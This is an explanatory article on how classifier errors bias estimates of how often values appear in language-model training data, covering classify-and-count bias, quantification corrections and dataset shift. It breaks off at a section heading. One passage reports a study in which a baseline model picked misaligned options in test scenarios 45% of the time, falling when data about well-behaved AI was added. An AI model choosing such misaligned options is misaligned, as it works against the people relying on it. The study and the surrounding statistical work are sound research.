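# Estimating how often values appear in training data when the classifier makes errors

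## What is being measured, and the usual way of measuring it

An audit of values in training data measures how often the texts a language model learns from express particular human values, such as honesty, tolerance or respect for rights. The result is usually a table of percentages, one for each value. The datasets hold tens of thousands to billions of texts, too many for anyone to read, so auditors label a sample by hand, use software to label the rest, and count the labels. The software makes mistakes, and a statistical literature, much of it older than the current interest in language models, covers how those mistakes affect the percentages and what auditors can do about them.

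These studies define "value" differently. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) sorts texts into seven broad categories from moral philosophy and neighbouring fields. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) defines a value as any behavioural trait that shows in the wording of a reply, such as curiosity or humour. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) treats a value as a position on a contested topic, measured by a text's stance (support, neutral or oppose). Despite these differences, the counting problem is the same, since each study labels texts and reports how common each label is.

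### The training data

A language model is trained in stages, each with its own kind of data. The first stage, pre-training, uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in web pages, books and other documents. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a pre-training dataset, contains 24 trillion tokens. The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses examples that pair an instruction with a good response, which the model learns to reproduce. The model is then trained on preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, and a person or another model has marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. This training makes responses of the chosen kind more likely. Preference datasets are often labelled RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

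An auditor has to decide what counts as one text, because the percentages depend on it. In preference data, the unit may be a whole exchange or a single response, and the auditor may count chosen and rejected responses separately. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) uses a smaller unit, the sentence, and 51.5% of the sentences in its training portion carry at least one value. Counting the same material by document would give a different figure.

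### Why anyone wants the shares

Some auditors only want to describe a dataset. Developers reuse public datasets repeatedly, and Obi and colleagues were responding to public concern that people knew little about the values these datasets put into models.

Others classify the data to build training sets from it. Arora and colleagues pooled four preference datasets, had a language model list the values in each response, and made a training subset for each of 15 values. A value needed at least 500 examples to be included, and the subsets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy. At the pre-training stage, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used a blocklist to find documents that discuss AI systems. It flagged 9.30% of the pre-training data, which they removed for one of their models and replaced with other text.

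The third motive is to explain how models behave, and there is experimental evidence that shares affect behaviour. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built eleven versions of a fine-tuning corpus from survey questions on which two demographic groups disagree, raising the share of one group's majority answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They trained three models on these mixtures by five routes, all of which began with supervised fine-tuning and some of which added preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. When the models answered directly, on questions whose content the training had covered, they sided with the larger group more often than its share of the corpus would suggest, whichever route was used. When they reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the corpus. On questions outside the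 training material, the effect was weaker. Preferences followed the mixture between about 30% and 70% and levelled off beyond that.

A small share of the training data can also affect a model's behavior. Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch on 500 billion tokens and tested them on scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. Their baseline model picked the misaligned option 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, at roughly 1% of the training tokens, reduced that to 9%. These documents closely matched the test scenarios, so 1% of ordinary web text on the subject might have much less effect. However, the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents.

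Audits of existing datasets give weaker evidence. Bhatia and colleagues estimated that 72.3% of the relevant texts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, are neutral on the topics they studied, while 67% of those in Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, are supportive. A small Llama model became markedly more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat and more supportive after training on Alpaca. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the shares as the controlled mixtures do. The same study found that chosen and rejected responses in two popular preference datasets hardly differ in stance, and that training on those pairs barely changed the models' values. An auditor of preference data may therefore care most about the difference between a value's share among chosen responses and its share among rejected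 ones, which could be a fraction of a percentage point.

### From taxonomy to percentages

The usual procedure begins with a taxonomy, a list of values with a definition for each. Researchers can take it from theory or from a developer's statement of what its model should be like, or they can derive it from the data. Arora and colleagues derived theirs from the data. They used a language model to generate free-form names for values, then picked their 15 values from the output.

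Next, people label a set of texts, called the annotated sample, according to the definitions. Normally several annotators label some of the same texts, and the researchers report how far they agree, often with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement on values can be poor. Arora and colleagues had three annotators per text check their subsets, and for 46% of the texts the annotators disagreed on whether any value was present.

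The researchers then need a classifier, meaning any procedure that takes a text and returns a label. They can train a fairly small model on part of the annotated sample and test it on the rest. Or they can write the definitions into a prompt and ask a large language model for the label, using the annotated sample only to check the answers. *Organize the Web* (2025), which sorts web pages by topic and format, combines the two approaches. Language models labelled a million pages, and then a larger, better model relabelled 100,000 of them. A classifier trained on those labels then processed a corpus of 200 billion tokens. The paper measures how well the classifier imitates the larger model, which does not show how often the larger model is wrong.

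Finally, researchers run the classifier over the audited corpus, which is larger and mostly unlabelled. If classifying the whole corpus is impractical, they classify a large random sample instead, as Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). The researchers then add up the labels, divide by the number of texts and publish the percentages. Statisticians call this last step classify and count.

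### The share as a property of a corpus

The quantity that all this work aims at is the share of a value, also called its prevalence: the fraction of texts in a corpus that truly carry the label. "Truly" here means that human annotators, applying the definitions, would assign it. Classify and count puts a different number on top of the fraction:

- share = texts that carry the value ÷ all texts in the corpus
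- classify-and-count estimate = texts that the classifier flags ÷ all texts in the corpus

The share of texts in which a value appears describes the corpus as a whole. Deleting half the texts that lack the value raises its share without changing the label of any remaining text. Estimating a share is also a different task from labelling individual texts, though a classifier can be used for both. *Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two surveys. A telephone company that wants to keep its customers needs to know which of them are about to leave, so that it can call them. A fast-food company asking people whether they like onions in cheeseburgers needs only the proportion who do.

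Audits of training data involve both selecting responses that express a value and estimating how common those responses are. Selecting honest responses for a training subset requires a correct label on each one, because any response wrongly labeled honest ends up in training, whereas estimating the percentage of a dataset that expresses honesty requires only a correct total. Researchers still tend to judge the classifier by the same scores for both tasks, and those scores come from the selection task.

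### Sensitivity, specificity, precision and F1

Suppose annotators label 1,000 texts for a single value, and a classifier labels the same texts without seeing their answers. Comparing the two sets of labels gives four counts (the numbers are invented).

| | Classifier flags the text | Classifier does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text has the value | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
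| Text lacks the value | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the probability that the classifier flags a text that has the value, here 80/100 = 0.80. Machine-learning papers usually call it recall, and it also goes by the name of true-positive rate. Specificity is the probability that the classifier does not flag a text that lacks the value, here 855/900 = 0.95. One minus the specificity is the false-positive rate, 0.05. Dividing each row of counts by its total in this way produces the confusion matrix, the table of probabilities of each predicted label given each true label. Its rows are 0.80 and 0.20 for texts with the value, 0.05 and 0.95 for texts without it. (Many authors use the same name for the raw counts.)

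Precision is the fraction of flagged texts that have the value, and it is calculated down a column rather than across a row, as 80/125 = 0.64. Because the column includes texts from both rows, precision depends on how many of each the sample contains. If the sample had more texts that lack the value, precision would fall even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Here that is 160/(160 + 45 + 20) = 0.71. F1 does not use the 855 true negatives. Papers that report a classifier's quality as a single number very often report either F1 or accuracy, the proportion of all labels that are right, which is 0.935 here.

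These measures do not all require the same annotation. Arora and colleagues had people check texts that their language model had marked as expressing a value, which gave a precision for each value, from 99% for violence down to 38% for empathy. They could not calculate sensitivity, because nobody looked for the responses that the model had missed. They suspect that precision for empathy was low partly because annotators expect a chatbot to sound kind and tend to notice empathy only when a response is unusually empathetic. If they are right, part of what the table would record as classifier error is uncertainty about what the label means.

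### One label per text, or several

Obi and colleagues gave each text exactly one of their seven values, so the shares add up to 100%. The confusion matrix for such a scheme has a row and a column for each value. With seven values there are 42 possible kinds of error, because each true label can be mistaken for any of the six others. Annotators also have to choose one value even when a text expresses several. A reply that explains a medical procedure in a comforting tone is both informative and empathetic, and the share of empathy will depend partly on how annotators label such cases.

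Other schemes can assign a text several values or none. Arora and colleagues extracted a list of values from each response. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes using a language model to label preference pairs from six datasets. The model labelled each pair 66 times, once for every value in its list, each time giving the probability that a judge devoted to that value would prefer the first response, the second, or neither.

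The standard way to measure shares under such schemes is to ask a separate yes/no question for each value, such as whether a text expresses honesty or whether it expresses humour. Each question then has its own two-by-two table, with its own sensitivity and specificity, and the resulting shares need not add up to a fixed total. Esuli and colleagues note that any method for estimating a yes/no share can be extended to several labels in this way. This approach ignores the fact that some values tend to occur together. Esuli and colleagues knew of only one earlier attempt at the several-label problem, and it also ended up treating the labels independently.

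### Quantification

The study of how to estimate shares using labelled examples is called quantification, or learning to quantify. The name comes from Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*. Forman wanted to know, for example, how many news articles each month concern terrorism, and distinguished that task from classification, which labels each item. A quantifier learns from a labelled set, then takes a whole unlabelled set and estimates how common each class is. González, Castaño and colleagues (2016), in *A Review on Quantification Learning*, credit Forman's paper with the first formal definition of the task in machine learning.

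Epidemiologists were already estimating the prevalence of diseases from imperfect screening tests by the 1960s, with the test in the role of the classifier. David Lewis, a researcher in text classification, described the task in 1995 and called it counting, but Esuli and colleagues report that the remark went essentially unnoticed. Around 2001, a separate group of researchers began estimating class shares in new data, but only to adjust their classifiers. As a result, the literature is scattered, and the same methods appear under names such as "class prior estimation" and "prevalence estimation".

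Few people who need these methods seem to know about them. In 2016 and 2017, SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, included a task to estimate the proportions of positive and negative tweets. Nearly all the entrants used classify and count. According to *LeQua@CLEF2022* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2021), they spent their effort on building a better classifier and did not change how they counted.

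## Why counting a classifier's predictions gives the wrong share

In the example of 1,000 texts above, classify and count gives 80 + 45 = 125 texts, or 12.5%, although the true share is 10%. The 45 false positives raise the count and the 20 missed texts lower it, and these errors cancel only if the two numbers happen to be equal.

The same sum works for any share:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

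The first term covers flagged texts that have the value, and the second covers flagged texts that don't. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive the formula from the law of total probability in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, for a medical test rather than a classifier. The formula gives an expected value, so an actual count will differ from it slightly by chance.

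Now keep the sensitivity at 0.80 and the specificity at 0.95, and change only the true share.

| True share | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reported share | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80% | 4.95% | 5.75% | +4.75 |
| 10% | 8% | 4.5% | 12.5% | +2.5 |
| 20% | 16% | 4% | 20% | 0 |
| 40% | 32% | 3% | 35% | −5 |

An auditor might check this classifier on an annotated corpus with a true share of 10% and consider the overcount tolerable. If the corpus being audited has a true share of 1%, counting the same classifier's predictions gives nearly six times the true share.

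The count is right only where false positives equal false negatives, that is, where (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share) = (1 − sensitivity) × true share. Solving for the true share gives the crossover point:

crossover = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

In the example, the crossover is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20) = 20%. Below it, so many texts lack the value that false positives outnumber misses, and the count is too high. Above it, misses outnumber false positives, and the count is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the error as (2 − sensitivity − specificity) × (crossover − true share), so the error grows in proportion to the distance from the crossover. The paper's example is a language model that grades answers with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Its crossover is 75%, so a labeller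 with those error rates would overstate the share of any value found in fewer than three quarters of the texts.

Experiments show the same pattern. Forman trained a text classifier on 100 positive and 100 negative examples and varied the percentage of positives in the test set. The classifier had an F1 of nearly 90%, but its counts were consistently off whenever the test set was not evenly split. In tests reported in *QuaPy* (2021), a paper on a software library for quantification, uncorrected counts also overestimated low shares and underestimated high ones.

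### Comparisons between corpora

It would be convenient if the error cancelled when an auditor compares two corpora. Part of it does. Subtracting the formula for one corpus from the formula for another removes the constant (1 − specificity), which leaves:

reported difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, which is 0.75 in the example. Two corpora with true shares of 1% and 10% differ by 9 points, but the auditor reports 5.75% and 12.5%, a difference of 6.75 points. Ratios are distorted more, because the constant stays in both numbers. The second corpus's true share is ten times the first's, but its reported share is only 2.2 times as large. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation*, which covers studies that match health records, calculates that true shares of 10% and 5% give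 a ratio of only 1.46 instead of 2, even with a higher sensitivity of 0.90 and the same specificity.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that researchers who want to compare models should therefore choose the labeller with the highest J. They describe two candidates tested on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violated a safety policy. Candidate A had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and candidate B had 0.57 and 0.92. B has the higher accuracy and F1, but A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49) and so preserves more of any difference between models. A is still the worse choice for estimating a single share without correction, because it flagged 19.6% of the responses and B flagged 11.6%, compared with the true 8.3%.

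All this assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on both corpora. If it does, the reported difference has the right sign as long as J is positive, but if the error rates differ, the sign can be wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a language model grade two other models' answers to mathematics questions. The two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the raw grades differed by 4.6 points in the opposite direction. The grader's estimated J was 0.40 on one model's answers and 0.52 on the other's.

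This is a serious problem when measuring small differences between chosen and rejected responses in preference data. Suppose both sets have a true share of 10%, but the classifier's specificity is 0.95 on chosen responses and 0.94 on rejected ones. The auditor then reports 12.5% and 13.4%, a gap of 0.9 points, even though the true shares are equal.

### A more accurate classifier can give a worse count

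Classification accuracy penalises the sum of false positives and false negatives, while the error in a count depends on the difference between them. Bunse, Moreo and Sebastiani (2024), in *A Tutorial on Quantification*, compare two classifiers on the same 600 items, 100 of which belong to the class of interest. Classifier 1 is 96% accurate:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the class | 95 | 5 | 100 |
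| Not in the class | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Total | 115 | 485 | 600 |

Classifier 2 is 90% accurate:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the class | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Not in the class | 30 | 470 | 500 |
| Total | 100 | 500 | 600 |

Classifier 1 makes 25 errors and counts 115 positive items when there are really 100. Classifier 2 makes 60 errors but counts exactly 100, because its false positives and false negatives cancel out. *Text Quantification* (Sebastiani, 2014) calls this the paradox of quantification and gives the extreme case of a classifier that mislabels all 2,000 items, half of them positive, and still gets the count right.

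Classifier 2's perfect count is an accident of the test set, so it isn't a good reason to choose that classifier. Its sensitivity is 0.70 and its specificity is 0.94, which put its crossover at 16.7%, exactly the true share among these 600 items. Classifier 1 has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.96. By the formula, classifier 2 gives the better count only when the true share is between about 7% and 22%. At a true share of 40%, classifier 1 reports 40.4% and classifier 2 reports 31.6%. Forman rejects tuning a classifier's threshold until its errors balance because they balance at only one share.

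Classification errors don't necessarily average out, even over a large number of texts. Meertens (2021), in *Misclassification Bias in Statistical Learning*, gives a hypothetical example with 140 million voters, 66 million for candidate A and 74 million for candidate B. A classifier predicts each person's vote from their tweets and is correct for 93% of A's voters and 87% of B's. Counting its predictions gives A 71 million votes and B 69 million, so the wrong candidate appears to win. An audit that uses predicted counts to determine whether more texts support a position than oppose it could go wrong in the same way.

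### Rare values

As a value gets rarer, the number of correct flags falls toward zero, but false flags remain. In the running example, the classifier flags 5% of texts even when none of them has the value. When the true share is 0.1%, it flags 5.1%, and more than 98% of those flags are false.

A much better classifier doesn't remove the problem. If 1,000 of a million texts have the value, a classifier that finds all 1,000 and has a false-positive rate of only 0.1% also flags 999 of the other 999,000 texts. About half of its flags are then false and the reported share is about twice the true one, even though the classifier is 99.9% accurate. It is also hard to show that a false-positive rate is this low. If annotators check 1,000 texts that lack the value and find no false flags, the 95% upper limit on the rate is still about 0.3%, three times the share the auditor wants to measure.

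Precision gives some warning, but only if someone measures it on the audited corpus. The classifier in the running example has a precision of 64% when the true share is 10%, but only 14% when it is 1%. An auditor who applies the 64% figure to a corpus with a true share of 1% will believe that most of the flags are right when about six in seven are wrong.

Edwards and colleagues describe an East African study in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study put the test's specificity at 0.969, a false-positive rate of 3.1%. That rate implies about seven false positives among 225 people, which could account for more than half of the positive results. Solving the formula for the true share gives 2.4%, but this estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is 3.7 points, mostly because the validation study included only 32 people without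 HIV.

### Why a larger corpus does not help

The formula does not include the size of the corpus. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that looks for solar panels in satellite images and correctly classifies 98% of roofs with panels and 97% of roofs without. In a town of 1,000 houses, 100 of them with panels, it counts 125, which is 25% too many. In a city of 10,000 houses, 1,000 of them with panels, it counts 1,250, which is also 25% too many.

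Classifying more texts reduces random variation but not bias, so the usual confidence interval becomes more misleading when read as a range for the true share. In the running example, a true share of 10% gives an expected count of 12.5%. For a random sample of 100 texts, a typical 95% interval runs from 6% to 19%, which includes the true share. For 1,000 texts it runs from 10.5% to 14.5%, which narrowly excludes the true share, and for a million it runs from 12.44% to 12.56%. Classifying the entire corpus eliminates sampling error, but the bias is still 2.5 percentage points.

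More training data can help only by lowering the classifier's error rates, and it may not lower them enough. Forman held the share of positives in the test set at 20% and enlarged the training set. The uncorrected count did not converge on 20%, but a count corrected for the error rates did, once there were enough positive examples.

### Several values at once

When each text gets exactly one of several values, every value can lose texts to the others and gain texts from them. The reported share of a value is then a sum over all the true values: the true share of each, multiplied by the probability that the classifier gives its texts the label in question. Suppose that a corpus has three values with true shares of 90% for usefulness, 8% for empathy and 2% for justice, and that the classifier has this (invented) confusion matrix:

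| True value | Labelled usefulness | Labelled empathy | Labelled justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Empathy | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Justice | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The classifier, which is 91% accurate overall, labels 47 of 1,000 texts as justice. Of these, 16 express justice, 4 express empathy and 27 express usefulness. Only 3% of usefulness texts are mislabeled as justice, but usefulness is so common that these errors outnumber the correct justice labels. The reported share of justice is therefore 4.7% instead of 2%. The count also overstates empathy, at 11.1% instead of 8%, and understates usefulness, at 84.2% instead of 90%.

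The reported share of justice also depends on how common the other two values are. In a corpus with 50% usefulness, 48% empathy and the same 2% justice, the classifier reports 5.5% justice. An auditor comparing the two corpora would see the reported share of justice rise by 0.8 points, although only the mix of the other two values had changed.

Counting predictions can also underestimate rare values. Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman (2017) point out in *Extended Methods to Handle Classification Biases* that a count may underestimate a class that the classifier often mistakes for another. This happens when the class loses more items to misclassification than it gains. One common cause is giving each item only its most likely label. If 1,000 texts each have a 30% chance of expressing justice and a 70% chance of expressing usefulness, about 300 of them express justice, but the rule gives none of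 them that label. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) found in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* that a commercial supplier of US voter files substantially undercounts African-American voters because it assigns race by this rule.

### Class weights and oversampling

Classifiers trained on data in which a value is rare tend to miss it. Forman notes that a method that maximises accuracy will favour the majority class in uncertain cases. Researchers often respond with a class-weighted loss, which gives more weight to training errors on the rare value, or with oversampling, which repeats the rare texts or adds synthetic ones. Undersampling instead removes some of the common texts. These techniques usually raise sensitivity and lower specificity, which raises the count of the rare value.

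In the simplest case, the size of the effect can be calculated from the odds. Suppose 10% of the training texts have the value and the researcher weights them so that both classes count equally. Each text with the value then counts nine times as much as a text without it. A classifier that fits the weighted data well will multiply the odds for every text by nine. A text with a 10% chance of having the value has odds of 1 to 9, which become even odds, so it gets a score of 50%. If the classifier flags every text that scores above 50%, it will flag every text whose real chance is above 10%.

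Suppose this changes the running example's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.90 and its specificity from 0.95 to 0.88. J rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.78, so the classifier has improved by that measure. But the crossover moves from 20% to 55%. A true share of 10% now produces a count of 19.8% instead of 12.5%, and a true share of 1% produces 12.8% instead of 5.75%.

Most of the evidence on these techniques comes from medical prediction. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of work on a popular oversampling method, reports that van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) showed that resampling made logistic regression strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class. Resampling did not make the model better at ranking cases, and moving the threshold gave the same balance between sensitivity and specificity. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026)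 found much the same on ten clinical datasets with over 600,000 patients. In one dataset, where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, oversampling to an even split left one model's ranking performance unchanged but multiplied its predicted odds by about 20, close to the factor of 24 that the change in class balance implies.

The effect is sometimes smaller. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested two kinds of decision-tree model on five datasets. Undersampling increased the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.052 to 0.186, but class weights increased it only to 0.058. F1 rose under each of these treatments, so a researcher who looked only at F1 would have missed the wider gap. Neither Andersen and colleagues nor Liu tested the kind of neural text classifiers that auditors use, so auditors have to measure the size of the shift in those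 classifiers.

Keeping the training data in its natural proportions doesn't guarantee a correct count either. When 20% of Forman's test texts were positive, the uncorrected count was most accurate when about 30% of the training set was positive. The formula also applies to a weighted classifier, as long as the auditor measures sensitivity and specificity after training, on texts not used in training.

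## How the audited data can differ from the annotated sample

Auditors usually measure a classifier's sensitivity and specificity on the annotated sample. Those rates may not apply to the audited corpus, depending on how its texts differ from those in the sample.

### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Let x stand for a text and y for its label, which is 1 if the text has the value and 0 if it doesn't. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability that a text drawn at random from a corpus is x and has the label y. It factors in two ways:

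p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Researchers classify differences between corpora by which of four terms stay the same. The first is p(y), the share of texts with the value. The second is p(x|y), the distribution of texts within a class, either those with the value or those without it. The third is p(x), the overall mix of texts, and the fourth is p(y|x), the probability that annotators would give a particular text the label.

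Under label shift, the share of examples with each label changes, but p(x|y), the distribution of text within each label, doesn't. For example, one preference dataset might contain more refusals than another, even though the refusals in both are alike and so are the other responses. Deleting some of the refusals at random would produce this kind of difference.

Under covariate shift, the mix of texts changes but p(y|x) doesn't. For example, an auditor might annotate casual chat and then audit long factual answers, but annotators would label any given text the same way in either dataset. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives the example of a system that tracks opinions about a politician on Twitter. When Twitter doubled the maximum length of tweets in 2017, longer tweets became more common, both positive and negative, but that did not change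 which tweets counted as positive.

Under concept shift, the same text would get a different label. One team might count any polite reply as respectful, while another requires the reply to acknowledge the reader's views. Under the stricter codebook, a smaller share of the same texts would count as respectful. González and colleagues knew of no quantification method designed for this case, and they expected any solution to need new labels.

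| | Share | Texts within each class | Mix of texts | Label for a given text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | changes | same | changes | usually changes in probability |
| Covariate shift | may change | change | changes | same |
| Concept shift | may change | change | may stay the same | changes |

Papers use the term "concept shift" differently. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026), for example, applies it only when the mix of texts stays the same.

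### Why precision changes with the share

The last column of the table may look odd for label shift, since the annotators haven't changed their minds. Bayes' rule explains it. In terms of odds:

odds that text x has the value = [p(x|y=1) / p(x|y=0)] × [share / (1 − share)]

Under label shift, the first factor stays the same for every text, so a change in the share multiplies the odds for every text by the same amount. In the running example, the share falls from 10% to 1%, and the second factor falls from 1/9 to 1/99, a factor of eleven. A text with a 50% chance of having the value in the annotated corpus has odds of 1 to 11 in the audited one, or about 8%. The chance changes for every text whose label isn't certain, because in practice x stands for whatever the classifier can detect about a text. Many different texts share the same x, and a smaller share of them have the value in the audited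 corpus.

The same rule explains why precision falls from 64% to 14% between these two corpora. The odds that a flagged text has the value start at 16 to 9 and are also divided by eleven. If the error rates stay the same and the share of texts with the value changes, precision must change too, unless the classifier never flags a text wrongly.

Accuracy also depends on the share, because it equals sensitivity × share + specificity × (1 − share). It is 93.5% at a share of 10%, 94.9% at 1% and 89% at 40%. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the classifier does slightly better on the 1% corpus than on the 10% corpus, despite the fall in precision. Precision and accuracy therefore depend on the test corpus as well as the classifier, so an auditor can't assume that figures measured on one corpus hold for another. The same applies to calibrated probabilities, which are scores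 that match observed frequencies. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, notes that a classifier calibrated on one distribution is unlikely to be calibrated on another.

### What each correction assumes

An auditor who has labels for one corpus but only texts from another must assume that some property of the first also holds in the second. Without such an assumption, the auditor cannot infer how often each value appears in the second corpus, as Tasche (2017) points out in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*. The methods in the following sections rely on different assumptions about which property stays the same.

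| Method | What it does | What must be the same in both corpora | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted classify and count (ACC) | Corrects the count using the error rates | Probability of each predicted label given the true label | Label shift |
| Probabilistic classify and count (PCC) | Averages the predicted probabilities | Probability of the label given the text | Covariate shift |
| Probabilistic adjusted classify and count (PACC) | Corrects that average | Average predicted probability within each true class | Label shift |
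| EM prior correction (SLD) | Updates the shares and the probabilities in turn until they agree | Full distribution of texts within each class | Label shift |

Plain classify and count does not correct for the classifier's errors. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, found that it can work if the classifier flags the right number of texts in its own training data and the share of texts expressing the value is nearly the same in the new data. An auditor who already knew that the share was nearly the same would have little reason to estimate it.

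ACC doesn't need full label shift, only that the classifier's outputs keep the same distribution within each class. Label shift guarantees this because a classifier always gives the same output for the same text. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove this as a lemma in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. The outputs can also keep the same distribution when the texts don't. For example, if texts that express honesty all became longer, a classifier that ignores length would be unaffected, and ACC would still give the right answer. Tasche (2017) relaxes label shift differently, allowing the texts within each class to change as long as the ratio p(x|y=1)/p(x|y=0) stays the same for every text. EM still finds the right share under that condition, but ACC may not, because the classifier's error rates can change.

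PCC has no such margin. Even if p(y|x) is the same in both corpora, the probability of the label given the classifier's score may differ. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.7 both to replies that console someone, 90% of which express empathy, and to polite customer-service replies, 50% of which do. If the annotated sample has equal numbers of each, 70% of the texts with this score express empathy, so the score is perfectly calibrated. If 90% of such texts in the audited corpus are customer-service replies, only 54% of the texts with this score express empathy, but PCC would still estimate 70%.

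*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows that this happens in general when a method replaces the full text with a summary, such as a score or a flag. In its example, each text is a single number, drawn from one bell curve if the text has the label and another if it doesn't. In the source data, 30% of texts have the label. The target data have higher numbers but the same probability of the label given the number, p(y|x), so about 76% of their texts have the label. Suppose a threshold on the number determines which texts are flagged. Applying the source fractions of flagged and unflagged texts that have the label to the target data then gives an estimate of at most about 65%, whatever the threshold.

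### Which assumption suits value labels

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, suggest choosing an assumption by asking whether the label produces the text or the text produces the label. For example, someone who likes a product writes a review that recommends it. If more buyers like the product, favourable reviews become more common but should still read much the same, which favours assuming label shift. When shoppers read a review and decide whether it is helpful, the text comes first, which favours assuming a fixed p(y|x). Card and Smith had earlier called these two kinds of label intrinsic and extrinsic.

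Value labels seem to be extrinsic, because annotators read a response and judge whether it expresses a value such as honesty, usually without knowing what the writer intended. If the annotators and definitions stay the same, a given text should get the same label wherever it comes from. Wu and Resnick make the same argument about readers who judge whether comments are toxic.

However, the argument is about the annotators' p(y|x), while PCC uses the classifier's estimate of it. A classifier learns that estimate from the annotated texts, and Tasche (2022) repeats Storkey's warning that the estimate may be badly biased for kinds of text that are rare in that sample but common in the new data. For example, a classifier trained on chat has little basis for assigning a probability to a long factual answer. A prompted language model may not have been trained on the annotated sample, but the auditor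 has still checked its probabilities only against those texts.

Label shift has a different weakness, which is that the texts within one value class vary between corpora. An honest reply may be a short admission of ignorance in casual chat and a page of careful qualifications in a factual dataset. González and colleagues describe a similar problem in counting plankton. Biologists often group many species into a few broad classes, and when one species multiplies, the make-up of its class changes. Values are also broad classes, so if the texts about respect for rights mostly concern privacy in one corpus and free speech in another, the classifier's sensitivity may differ between them. Labelling privacy and free speech separately would restore label shift if the texts within each narrower class did not vary between the corpora.

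Label shift is more plausible when a developer has built the corpus from labels, for example by instructing a model to write a set number of refusals or by deleting a random half of the texts that annotators had marked as hostile. For ordinary collected text, neither label shift nor a fixed p(y|x) is a safe assumption, although a fixed p(y|x) is somewhat easier to defend as long as the audited texts resemble the annotated ones.

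The choice of what to assume is stable between the annotated sample and the audited data can matter more than the sample size. Wu and Resnick had crowdworkers label about 1,150 comments on news stories from each of Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube, all posted in August 2021. They then used Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, to estimate the share of toxic comments in each week of 2022. They made one set of estimates assuming that the probability of toxicity at each score was stable, and another assuming that the distribution of scores within each class (toxic and non-toxic) was stable. The two sets differed by far more than sampling error could explain. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X appeared more toxic than Reddit under the first assumption and less toxic under the second.

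In May 2022 the API began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick recalibrated the new version on the same labelled comments. Estimates that assumed stable class distributions still fell sharply, while those that assumed a stable probability at each score changed only slightly. Toxicity is unlikely to have dropped just then, so they took this as evidence for the stable probability. The evidence is fairly weak, because averaging probabilities dampens any change. If every score corresponds to a probability between 20% and 60%, the estimated share must stay in that range, whatever the true share is. Methods that assume stable class distributions instead exaggerate changes and sometimes return 0% or 100%.

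The choice of assumption matters less when the classifier is better. In Wu and Resnick's simulations, the wrong assumption caused errors of up to about seven percentage points with a strong classifier, but with a weak one it produced an estimate of 98% when the true share was 33%.

### Checks an auditor can run

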